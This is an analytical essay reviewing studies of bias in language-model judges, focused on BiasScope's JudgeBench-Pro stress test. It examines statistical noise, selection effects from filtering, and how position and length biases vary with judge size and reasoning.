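Even without b and c, it is possible to estimate how much the error rate would vary by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models that had answered the same questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores, which measures its typical chance variation, was usually close to

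SE ≈ √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the score and N the number of questions. With an error rate of 36.7% and 620 pairs, this gives 1.9 points, or 12 pairs. A rise would have to exceed 3.8 points to be significant. The rule may overstate the noise here, since a single judge probably agrees with itself more than two different models agree with each other. If a rewrite changed only 10% of the verdicts, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the threshold 2.5.

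The 14 accepted biases of Qwen3-8B compare as follows, using the larger standard error and each round's own baseline.

| Accepted biases | Rise (points) | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration, educational, accuracy, educational value, explanation | 8.4 to 10.1 | 4.3 to 5.2 |
| Length, confirmation, information, actionable information | 5.2 to 6.8 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Numerical, formatting, action | 3.8 to 4.2 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
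| Stereotype, moral licensing | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for most of the biases on this list, but the bottom two are indistinguishable from noise and the three above them are borderline.

Testing many candidates requires a higher threshold because each test is another chance for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 14 tests, it raises the threshold to 2.9 standard errors, or 5.6 points. Seven of the biases clearly pass, and information bias is right at the threshold. Strictly, the correction should also count the candidates that failed, which would raise the threshold further.

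Several of the seven biases are also similar. By the teacher's definitions, "educational value bias" and "educational bias" both favor instructive detail over concise, correct answers, and "elaboration bias" and "explanation bias" differ little from them. Some of this preference for detail may come from the judge's prompt, which calls for the more helpful answer as well as the more accurate one.

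Qwen3-8B's error rate on the original pairs also varied between rounds. Moral licensing would have shown no increase in error rate when measured against the third round's baseline.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness from a model's choice of words by always picking the likeliest next token, but it does not fully solve this problem because tiny rounding differences can still change which token that is. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B received the same prompt alone and in a batch of eight copies, the two outputs diverged at the 58th token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a larger effect. Across 12 hardware and batch settings, the standard deviation of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics exam reached 9%.

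Answer order can also add noise, because BiasScope shows each pair in one random order and doesn't swap the answers as Tan and colleagues do.

An automated search can apply a stricter rule, as Arcuschin and colleagues show. They test each hypothesis on 766 to 2,500 inputs, separate from the 30 used to generate the hypotheses, and accept it only if it passes McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. Another language model first removes hypotheses whose rewrites change more than the intended feature. The 3.7-point religion effect had a p-value below one in a million with 2,500 applications. With 620 applications and the same share of changed decisions, the p-value would be about 0.015, too high to pass after correcting for 14 tests.

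### The long lists of weak judges

The acceptance rule matters most for weak judges because their many mistakes generate many candidate biases. At an error rate of 50%, the standard error on 620 pairs is about 2 points, and about 48 of every 100 harmless candidates would pass. That is as many as Qwen2.5-1.5B has on its entire list.

Chance alone cannot explain LLaMA-3.1-8B's list of accepted biases. They raised its error rate by an average of 10.2 points, while harmless candidates that pass by luck show an average rise of only about 1.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B's average of 4.7 points is more ambiguous, because a list of ten real biases with rises of 10 points each and 17 harmless ones would give the same figure.

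Small differences in length between lists also mean little. The extra request for an explanation in step 3 increased the number of biases on the list from 43 to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 25 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B. Validating candidates only at the end of the search, instead of in every round, reduced the number from 29 to 27 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 27 to 21 for Qwen2.5-7B. Lai and colleagues present both results as support for their design, but luck in the validation step could produce differences this small.

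More data would help. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect an effect of a given size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here V is the variance of the per-question difference, δ is the effect, and the constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. For a judge near 50%, V is about 0.25 by Wang's rule. JudgeBench's 620 pairs are then enough to detect a 5.6-point rise, but detecting a 2-point rise would take about 4,900. Repeating each verdict and averaging the results also reduces the noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

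Neither remedy would show whether the named cue or the rewriting itself misled the judge. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes both "simplification bias", a preference for simpler explanations, and "complexity bias", a preference for more complex ones, as well as both "novelty bias" and "familiarity bias". Each passed on the same JudgeBench questions, so the judge made more errors when the teacher simplified the wrong answers and also when it complicated them. This could be due to chance, or the judge could have opposite preferences on different kinds of questions. Or almost any rewrite by a model nearly 50 times the judge's size may make a wrong answer more persuasive. Lai and colleagues took the ten biases in JudgeBench-Pro from the Qwen2.5-1.5B list.

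## The JudgeBench-Pro test on larger models

Lai and colleagues turned those ten biases into JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench, and ran five larger judges on it. All five made more mistakes on it than on the original pairs. This is the direct evidence that biases found on a small model matter for closed ones.

### Construction

BiasScope's rewriting step produced ten new versions of each of the 620 JudgeBench pairs, one for each bias, or 6,200 in total. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight judge about 20 times the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B, then evaluated every pair in both orders. A pair stayed in the set only if Qwen3-32B picked the wrong answer both times, which left 1,341 pairs (21.6%).

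Four researchers checked these pairs by hand. At least two compared the answers in each pair, and if they disagreed, the other two reviewed it. For code and open-ended questions, where it is harder to tell whether answers are equivalent, the researchers also consulted the consensus of three language models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. Agreement among the researchers was 0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They removed 163 pairs whose answers reached the same result, which left 1,178.

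The paper does not name the ten biases or say how many original questions remained. Each question can appear up to ten times, so the 1,178 pairs could come from as few as 118 questions.

### Results for the five judges

| Judge | Weights | Released | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | May 2024 | 36.7% | 74.7% | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | December 2024 | 37.4% | 67.5% | 30.1 |
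| Kimi-K2 | open | July 2025 | 27.4% | 56.0% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open | August 2025 | 23.4% | 47.5% | 24.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | closed | June 2025 | 11.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |

The error rate rises by 25.9 points on average. Lai and colleagues emphasize that even strong judges have error rates above 50% on JudgeBench-Pro, which is true of three of the five. They also describe DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 as closed-source, but the developers of both models have published the weights. The only closed judges in the test are therefore GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao, and their results differ more than those of any other pair in the table. The gap between them is just as clear within individual subjects.

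| Subject | GPT-4o | Doubao-Seed-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 38.9% → 60.8% | 2.9% → 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 37.2% → 72.6% | 19.4% → 30.5% |
| Mathematics | 26.8% → 75.2% | 6.8% → 21.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.3% → 80.7% | 5.3% → 2.0% |

On reasoning questions, GPT-4o picked the wrong answer in four out of five pairs. Doubao did so in one out of 50, slightly less often than on the original pairs, so whatever misled Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o on these questions had no visible effect on Doubao.

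Chance is unlikely to explain the larger rises. If the 1,178 pairs were independent, the standard error of GPT-4o's rate would be 1.3 points. In the worst case, where there are only 118 questions and the verdicts on all versions of a question are identical, it would be 4 points, far below GPT-4o's 38-point rise. In that case, Doubao's 8.5-point rise would be only about twice its standard error.

GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for the closed judges of late 2026. In a test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra misjudged only 6.9% of JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs, and of the five judges in this section only Doubao comes close. GPT-4o also had a strong position bias, while Lukassen and colleagues found almost none in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. JudgeBench is also unusually hard for GPT-4o, because Tan and colleagues drew those 350 pairs from questions at the edge of its ability,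 where a small influence can change a verdict.

### How the filter can raise an error rate

JudgeBench-Pro contains only pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong. Some of these pairs were probably hard before anyone rewrote them, and other judges will tend to fail on them too. Lai and colleagues compare each judge's error rate on these pairs with its rate on all of JudgeBench, so the rise in errors reflects both the cues and the selection of pairs.

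An invented example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose the rewrites change no verdicts. Of 1,000 pairs, 760 are ordinary and 240 are misleading, perhaps because the wrong answer rests on a common misconception. The filter judge is wrong in both orders on 80% of the misleading pairs and 3.2% of the ordinary ones. A second judge is wrong on 80% of the misleading pairs and 23% of the ordinary ones.

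| Invented pairs | All pairs | Second judge's errors on them | Pairs the filter keeps | Second judge's errors on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 240 | 192 | 192 | 154 |
| Ordinary | 760 | 175 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 367 | 216 | 160 |

The filter keeps 21.6% of the pairs, as in the real test. The second judge's error rate is 36.7% on all pairs and 74% on the pairs that the filter keeps, almost the same as GPT-4o's, even though the cues have no effect on it. The example's numbers were picked to match the real test, so it shows only that selection could account for the whole rise in error rate.

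The size of the effect depends on how much the two judges' errors overlap. Let f be the share of pairs that the filter keeps, e the second judge's error rate on all pairs, and ρ the correlation between the filter keeping a pair and the second judge getting it wrong. If the cues have no effect, the error rate on the kept pairs is

e′ = e + ρ √(e(1 − e)(1 − f) / f)

With f = 0.216, a correlation of 0.41 would produce GPT-4o's entire rise. The corresponding correlations are 0.30 to 0.34 for the two DeepSeek models and Kimi-K2, and 0.14 for Doubao. None of these is implausibly high. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which compares judges' verdicts with human votes, reports that judges tend to disagree with the humans on the same cases. A majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge, as expected if their errors overlap. However, that study concerns human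 preferences, and the overlap could be smaller on questions with objective answers.

An error rate above 50% does not rule out this explanation. A judge that could not tell which answer was right would be wrong about half the time, so something must be drawing GPT-4o toward the wrong answers. It could be a bias or a factual error that GPT-4o shares with Qwen3-32B. Two judges that have the same fact wrong will both prefer the answer that repeats the error, whatever its style.

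The 21.6% survival rate does not show that the cues worked, either. In the test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-32B got 33.1% of the unaltered GPT-4o pairs wrong without a chain of thought. Even without the cues, a judge with that error rate could be wrong in both orders on 21.6% of pairs and in just one order on another 23%. Lai and colleagues do not report how many of the original pairs Qwen3-32B misjudged in both orders, which would show how much the cues added.

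The published figures indicate that the filter changed the mix of questions. Based on the error rates by subject, knowledge questions make up roughly 57% of JudgeBench-Pro, compared with 46% of JudgeBench, while mathematics falls from 18% to roughly 9%. This shift would by itself raise GPT-4o's error rate by only about one point, but the filter may also have kept the hardest questions within each subject. Pairs with two matching answers also became more common, making up 12.2% of the pairs that passed the filter, compared with 8.5% in the earlier sample of rewritten pairs.

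The filter is defensible because a stress test should be difficult, and discarding the pairs that a strong judge handles easily is an efficient way to make it so. The previous section's results also indicate that the cues affected two smaller judges, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without any filter, so it would be surprising if they had no effect on GPT-4o.

Those unfiltered results, however, suggest a much smaller effect. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o both started with an error rate of 36.7% on JudgeBench. When the teacher rewrote all the wrong answers, Qwen3-8B's error rate rose by 6 points, to an average of 42.7%. GPT-4o's rose by 38 points on the filtered pairs. The two tests used different lists of biases, and GPT-4o could be more susceptible than Qwen3-8B, but the filter is the more obvious reason for a difference this large.

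### The human check and the length check

Lai and colleagues say they manually verified that the misjudgments stemmed from bias. If so, the selection of hard pairs would matter less, because they would have removed the pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong for other reasons. But they describe only checking whether the two answers were equivalent, and they report removing only the 163 pairs with matching results.

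This check is useful for removing rewrites that accidentally corrected the wrong answer, and the high agreement among the researchers makes the remaining labels credible. But the check cannot show why Qwen3-32B chose a wrong answer, because that requires knowing what the model would have chosen without the cue.

The check even makes the reported rises slightly too small, because JudgeBench still contains pairs with matching answers, on which no judge can do better than guess. These make up about 6.6% of its pairs by GPT-OSS-120B's count. If GPT-4o and Doubao each got half of them wrong, GPT-4o's error rate on the other original pairs was 35.8%, about a point below its reported baseline. Doubao's baseline would fall from 11.9% to 9.2%, increasing its rise to about 11 points.

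The other reply concerns length. Rewriting the wrong answers in JudgeBench-Pro raised their average length from 450 tokens to 488, an 8.4% increase that Lai and colleagues call marginal. The correct answers average 438 tokens, so the gap between the two grew from 12 tokens to 50. The increase may also be much larger than average for some pairs.

Still, length is one of the weaker objections. The increase in length is far smaller than in the RewardBench experiment, where added text accounted for most of the effect on two small judges. Padding also seems to have little effect on current judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used answers that Ye and colleagues had lengthened and found that 94–99% of pairwise verdicts stayed the same when the rejected answer was longer. Length may have affected GPT-4o more, but it is unlikely to explain a 38-point rise on its own.

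### Ten biases in one number

Lai and colleagues report error rates by subject but not by bias, so even if the cues caused the whole rise in errors, a team could not learn from the results which biases to guard against. Two of the ten cues could account for nearly all of GPT-4o's additional errors, and a different two for nearly all of Doubao's.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which uses a more informative format. It reports a separate figure for each judge on each of 12 biases, along with the judge's accuracy on the same data without the cues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of the 12, which an average would not show.

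The pooled figure also covers only bias toward the cue. JudgeBench-Pro always puts the cue on the wrong answer. If a judge is biased against the cue, the rewrite helps it find the correct answer, and the pair is less likely to pass a filter that keeps only errors. Judges often react this way. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 97% of the verdicts that changed after an emotional rewrite moved away from the rewritten answer, as did 89% of those that changed after a fabricated citation. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can verify each requirement in a set of instructions, also found that altering the prompt or the response sometimes made verdicts worse and sometimes corrected them. JudgeBench-Pro discards most such corrections.

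In its defense, the claim that a search on a small model can uncover "relevant" biases is modest. It holds if some of the ten biases affect a closed judge, even if nobody knows which. But a team that wants to correct its judge, or warn users about it, needs to know which biases affect it.

### The contribution of the small judge

Lai and colleagues stress that the ten biases came from Qwen2.5-1.5B and conclude that their approach is economical. But in building JudgeBench-Pro, they used that model's mistakes and error rate only to shape the list of biases. The 72-billion-parameter teacher wrote the cues, and Qwen3-32B determined which pairs to keep.

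GPT-4o's result is therefore better evidence about Qwen3-32B than about Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Qwen3-32B was wrong in both orders, GPT-4o was wrong about three-quarters of the time and Doubao about one-fifth of the time. A team could use the cases Qwen3-32B got wrong to find difficult ones for a judge like GPT-4o. But this finding is about shared errors, and it would be much the same if the list of biases had come from a textbook.

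A control list of biases would show whether the small judge's verdicts mattered. The teacher would write ten candidate biases that BiasScope had rejected for Qwen2.5-1.5B into the same wrong answers, and Qwen3-32B would filter the results in the same way. If GPT-4o's error rate again rose to about 75%, the small judge's verdicts would have been irrelevant to the choice of biases. Without this control, the test can't distinguish transfer from a general weakness for well-written wrong answers. Such a weakness is a real possibility because Qwen2.5-1.5B's list contains opposite biases.

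One could fairly defend BiasScope as a way to build hard tests by treating the three models as a single method. All of them have open weights, and together they may still cost less than a search on a closed judge. It then doesn't matter which model was responsible, as long as the resulting pairs mislead closed judges. But this defense means giving up the more interesting claim that a very small judge shares its biases with a large one.

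Some indirect evidence supports using a small model to draw up the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model with 7 billion parameters and derived six suspected biases. GPT-4o then added such biases to rejected answers, changing as little else as possible. Training on the resulting pairs improved three reward models on JudgeBiasBench and on RewardHackBench, another test of this kind, and largely preserved their performance on JudgeBench. The list was evidently useful for more than one model, but the experiment does not extend to closed judges because training requires access to the weights.

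### A rerun that would settle the question

The missing baseline requires no new verdicts. All five judges have already evaluated the 620 original pairs, so the researchers only need to look up the results for the originals with surviving versions, counting each original once per surviving version. The cues explain very little of GPT-4o's 74.7% error rate if it was already wrong on 70% of these originals, but much more if it was wrong on 40%.

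This comparison would still somewhat overstate the effect of the cues, because the filter selected particular rewrites as well as hard questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge is wrong on half of a group of borderline pairs. Half of the rewrites raise its error rate on these pairs to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so on average they have no effect. A filter judge with the same error rates, whose verdicts in the two orders are independent, keeps 49% of the more misleading rewrites and 9% of the less misleading ones. The first judge's error rate is then 64% on the kept rewrites and 50% on the originals, a spurious rise of 14 points even though the questions are the same.

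The remedy is to skip the filter and give each judge all 6,200 rewritten pairs, along with the 620 originals and 620 control rewrites without a cue. Showing every pair in both orders would take 14,880 verdicts per judge. This would measure the effect of each bias separately, on 620 pairs. If a judge starts with a 7% error rate, as the best current ones do, 620 pairs are enough to detect a rise of about 3 points for a single bias, before any correction for testing ten biases. Adding the control list of ten rejected candidates would take another 12,400 verdicts.

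Both parts of this design have precedents. *Judging the Judges* crossed five judge models with different debiasing strategies, benchmarks and types of bias, so each factor can be compared separately. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), a study of how benchmarks grade AI scientists, used "null edits" as a control. On one benchmark, the grader's response was 0.21 for the edits under study and 0.08 for null edits, so more than a third of the apparent reaction also occurred with the control.

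As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a rerun, or any results for newer judges on JudgeBench-Pro. The conference poster by Lai and colleagues repeats the finding of error rates above 50% without additional controls. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and adds no measurements. Testing newer judges on the 1,178 filtered pairs alone would not show whether they have the ten biases. By the formula above, a judge with a 7% error rate on JudgeBench and the same correlation as Doubao would be wrong on about 14% of those pairs even if it had none of the biases.

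## How much bias remains as judges get stronger

Position bias and length bias are the best test of whether a bias found in a small judge is as strong in a large one, because researchers have measured each separately in judges of many sizes. Stronger judges usually show smaller biases, but how much smaller depends on the test pairs, whether the judge reasons before answering, and how researchers calculate the bias.

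### Position and padding on one dataset

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured bias in four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. It used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The effect of adding a fixed, harmless string of padding fell from 54.7% to about 13%. Accuracy and the share of changed verdicts had a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges.

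That correlation is less impressive than it looks. The four MiniMax models are nearly equal in accuracy, so it rests on about five distinct points. Part of it is also arithmetic. When a swap changes a verdict, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. If f is the share of pairs where this happens and s is the judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs, then over both orders

accuracy = (1 − f) × s + f / 2

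When f is 32%, position bias alone limits a judge's accuracy to 84%, even if the judge is right on all the remaining pairs.

Yang and colleagues call the result an association and do not claim a mechanism. They also did not test any closed judges from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for bias.

### Twelve biases in small and large judges

JudgeBiasBench, the twelve-bias test from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, includes some closed models. Its main measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is present. The last column of the table instead shows the net rise in the error rate, calculated from the published counts of changed verdicts.

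| Judge | Length | Position | All twelve | Net rise in errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0% | 25.4% | 12.4% | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 2.1 |

Qwen3-8B is about twice as biased as Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the main measure, which counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong when cues are added. It is five times as biased by the net figure, which subtracts the verdicts that change from wrong to right. Claude made 384 new errors with the cues but also corrected 291 old ones, so much of its 10.2% on the main measure may be noise or a reaction against the cue. The test did not repeat any judgments with the prompt unchanged, which would have shown how often verdicts change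 by chance.

The length figures may also make strong judges look more robust than they are. To remove rewrites that had changed which answer was better, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the new pairs and kept only those where it still preferred the better answer. This cut the length set from 500 pairs to 291. The filter probably also discarded pairs on which the added length misled Gemini, and other strong judges may share some of those mistakes. JudgeBench-Pro's filter has the opposite effect. The researchers did not filter the position pairs this way, and on those pairs the gap between Qwen3-8B and Claude is still wide.

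A more direct test of size in the same paper used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Bias fell with size in models that wrote out their judgments as text, but was low and roughly constant in models trained to return only a score. All of these models had first been trained on examples designed to make them resist the twelve biases, so the trend is weak evidence about judges without that training.

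The training made more difference than many increases in size would. It reduced the rate for the text-writing Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%, close to Claude's 10.2%. The model's accuracy on the original pairs barely changed, from 71.8% to 72.1%, compared with 83.9% for Claude. A small judge can therefore nearly match a large one on this measure and still be much less accurate.

### Recent frontier judges

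*To Jev or Not to Jev*, the most current comparison, tests typed decision models alongside Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. All judges received the same rubric, which prohibited rewarding length, formatting or a confident tone. Without reasoning, the text-writing judges returned only a verdict and a probability. The table covers 350 JudgeBench pairs. Accuracy combines both answer orders, and the last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

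| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy | Changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 54.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 65.6% | 43.1% |
| Kev-4B | 4 billion | 66.6% | 38.6% |
| Kev-9B | 9 billion | 69.1% | 38.3% |
| DReX v1.5 | 9 billion | 69.1% | 18.0% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 76.0% | 21.1% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 27 billion | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Haiku 5.5 | undisclosed | 70.1% | 29.3% |
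| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | undisclosed | 84.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | undisclosed | 93.1% | 1.4% |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | undisclosed | 94.7% | 2.6% |

Qwen3.5-4B and the last five judges except pplx-decider write text. The rest, including pplx-decider, are decision models. A judge that chose at random would change half its verdicts, on average, when the two answers swapped positions. Kev-0.8B changed 68%, so it must often have picked the same position regardless of the answers.

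The general trend matches that of Yang and colleagues. Accuracy and the share of verdicts changed by swapping the order have a correlation of about −0.91 across the 22 judges for which the study has both figures. But the trend predicts individual judges poorly. Kev-9B and DReX v1.5 have the same size and accuracy, yet the swap changed twice as many of Kev-9B's verdicts. A straight line through the 22 judges would predict a negative share for Opus 5.5, which is impossible. Closed models also don't always do better than open ones, since Haiku was far more sensitive to order than either 27-billion-parameter model.

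Length bias tracks accuracy less closely than order bias does. The test uses 1,350 pairs from RM-Bench, which presents answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. Kev-4B was right on 87.6% of pairs when the better answer was more elaborate and on 61.6% when the worse answer was, a loss of 26.0 points. The study gives two estimates of this loss for each text-writing judge: 14.9 and 19.2 points for Haiku, and 8.7 and 11.3 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But pplx-decider, whose verdicts barely changed with answer order, still lost 23.3 points. Across the 16 judges tested for both biases, accuracy correlates at about −0.83 with verdict changes caused by order and −0.60 with the loss when the worse answer is more elaborate.

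So a judge can lose one bias as it gets stronger but keep another. In the same study, fake citations and an emotional tone swayed the frontier judges about as much as they swayed Kev-4B, or more.

### An audit that found almost no length bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reached a very different conclusion about length in *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges from nine providers. They used pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts, and calculated how strongly the difference in length between the two answers correlated with each judge's verdict. A value of 0 means no correlation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Every judge scored below 0.011, including the small Qwen 3 8B.

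Five of these judges also appear in *Judging the Judges*, which measures length bias by experiment. It used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, on average about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have declared each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Correlation with length | Preference for the expanded answer |
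|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The correlation measures how far length explains verdicts on an ordinary mixture of pairs, while the expanded pairs show the effect of length when two answers are about equally good. In MT-Bench, the longer answer differs from the shorter one in many ways besides length. If it is often worse, a judge can favor length and still pick the shorter answer about as often as the longer one. The expanded pairs hold the content nearly constant, so even a slight preference for length decides the verdict.

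The correlations are also oddly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 from zero, yet all 21 are within 0.011 of it. Because the judges mostly agree with one another, their correlations are not independent, and a single coincidence could have made them all small. They could also be small because of how they were calculated. The audit showed each pair in both orders. If the calculation recorded which position won each time but kept one fixed length difference per pair, the two orders would cancel out and every judge's correlation would be near zero. Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from one rubric and one measure of length, and does not mean that the bias is gone.

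The amount of position bias found also depends on how it is measured. The audit's headline figure is how far a judge's rate of picking the first answer departs from 50%. MiniMax M2.7's rate was only 2 points from 50%, although swapping the answers changed 18.1% of its verdicts. Some of those changes were noise, since two identical runs of this judge disagreed on roughly 11% of pairs. For others, the judge may have favored the first answer on some questions and the second on others, which would cancel out in the overall rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports this pattern in GPT-4.1-mini, which had no significant overall preference for either position across 29 questions but showed a significant position effect on 24 of them individually.

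Even the ranking of judges by position bias can change with the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same position bias in the audit. On the pairs of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Haiku 4.5 gave position-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 329, although Haiku is the newer model. Nearly all of Haiku's clear preferences were for the second summary.

### Reasoning without added size

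Frontier judges are usually larger than proxy judges, and they often reason before answering. Comparing a small judge that answers at once with a large one that reasons therefore mixes the effects of size and reasoning. Some models can run with or without reasoning, so the effect of reasoning can be measured while holding size constant.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with small Qwen3 models in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They ran the bias tests on Qwen3-4B, using samples from RewardBench. Reasoning raised the share of verdicts that survived a swap from 83.4% to 91.3%. When a language model had lengthened the worse answer, the share of unchanged verdicts rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. The gain in position consistency varied by type of question:

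| RewardBench category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Harder chat | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% |

Reasoning made no difference on ordinary chat, where the judge was already about 95% accurate. On the mathematics and coding questions in the last row, it removed most of the order effect and raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. The experiment did not repeat runs under identical settings, and the two modes used slightly different sampling settings. Noise may therefore account for part of these changes, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gain in one category and none in another.

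With reasoning, the frontier model GPT-5.6 also showed less position bias. The share of its JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the answer order was swapped fell from 9.7% to 1.4%. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-4B on the same pairs from 65.6% to 84.0%, level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but that run used only one answer order, so it does not show whether position bias fell. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias in language models more generally is usually stronger in models below 32 billion parameters and that reasoning nearly removes it.

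But reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Norman and colleagues turned it off or limited it wherever they could, and swapping the order of the answers still changed only 2.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's JudgeBench verdicts, compared with 36.7% of Qwen 3 8B's. A strong model can evidently settle many of these questions without an extended chain of thought, though a weaker one may need it.

For a proxy search, whether the small judge reasons may therefore matter as much as its size. If a team's frontier judge reasons, a small judge that also reasons would be a closer match. But some models are too small for reasoning to help. With reasoning on, Qwen3-0.6B still got fewer than half of the harder chat pairs right.

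### Difficulty relative to ability

The audit by Norman and colleagues lets us compare the same judges on two kinds of questions. The last column below gives an upper estimate of how many JudgeBench verdicts would change if the same judge were run again with nothing changed, calculated from how often single runs differed from the judge's majority verdict.

| Judge | Changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Changed by a swap, JudgeBench | Changed on a repeat, JudgeBench |
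|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Llama 3.3 70B was more than three times as sensitive to answer order on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less sensitive on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed no more of these two models' verdicts than repeating the same comparison might have, so they show no measurable position bias there.

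A simple model accounts for this pattern. Suppose a judge sees one answer as ahead of the other by some margin, and being shown first adds a bonus b. Swapping the answers changes the verdict only if the margin is smaller than b. If the margins are spread evenly between −m and m, then

share of verdicts changed = b / m

If two judges both have a bonus of 1, a weak judge that detects little difference between the answers (m = 3) changes 33% of its verdicts, while a strong judge (m = 12) changes 8%. The strong judge changes fewer only because it has fewer close calls. On harder pairs, where its m falls to 4, it changes 25%.

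On this account, JudgeBench questions are close calls for Llama 3.3 70B because it often can't identify the correct answer, while Opus 4.6 usually can. Many MT-Bench pairs are matters of taste, so they remain close calls even for stronger judges. The biases themselves may also differ in strength between judges, and a flip rate alone cannot distinguish a larger bonus from a smaller margin between the answers.

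Length bias within a single model also seems to depend on how difficult the pairs are. The pairs from Ye and colleagues were easy for Kev-4B, which was right on 89.3% of the originals, and added length barely affected it. On RM-Bench, it did 26 points worse when the wrong answer was more elaborate. When it was given a correct reference answer, it instead did 1.9 points better on those pairs. The reference made the correct answer easier to recognize, but it also changed the question from which answer is better to whether an answer agrees with the reference, so the improvement may not come from reduced difficulty alone.

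These results show that no fixed factor converts a small judge's effect size to a large one's. The order effect in Qwen 3 8B is about five times that in Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench and about 17 times on JudgeBench. Parameter count can't be used to predict the ratio, because the effect differs by a factor of two or more between models of equal size. A bias measured in a small judge is still a warning that it may matter wherever the frontier judge is unsure.

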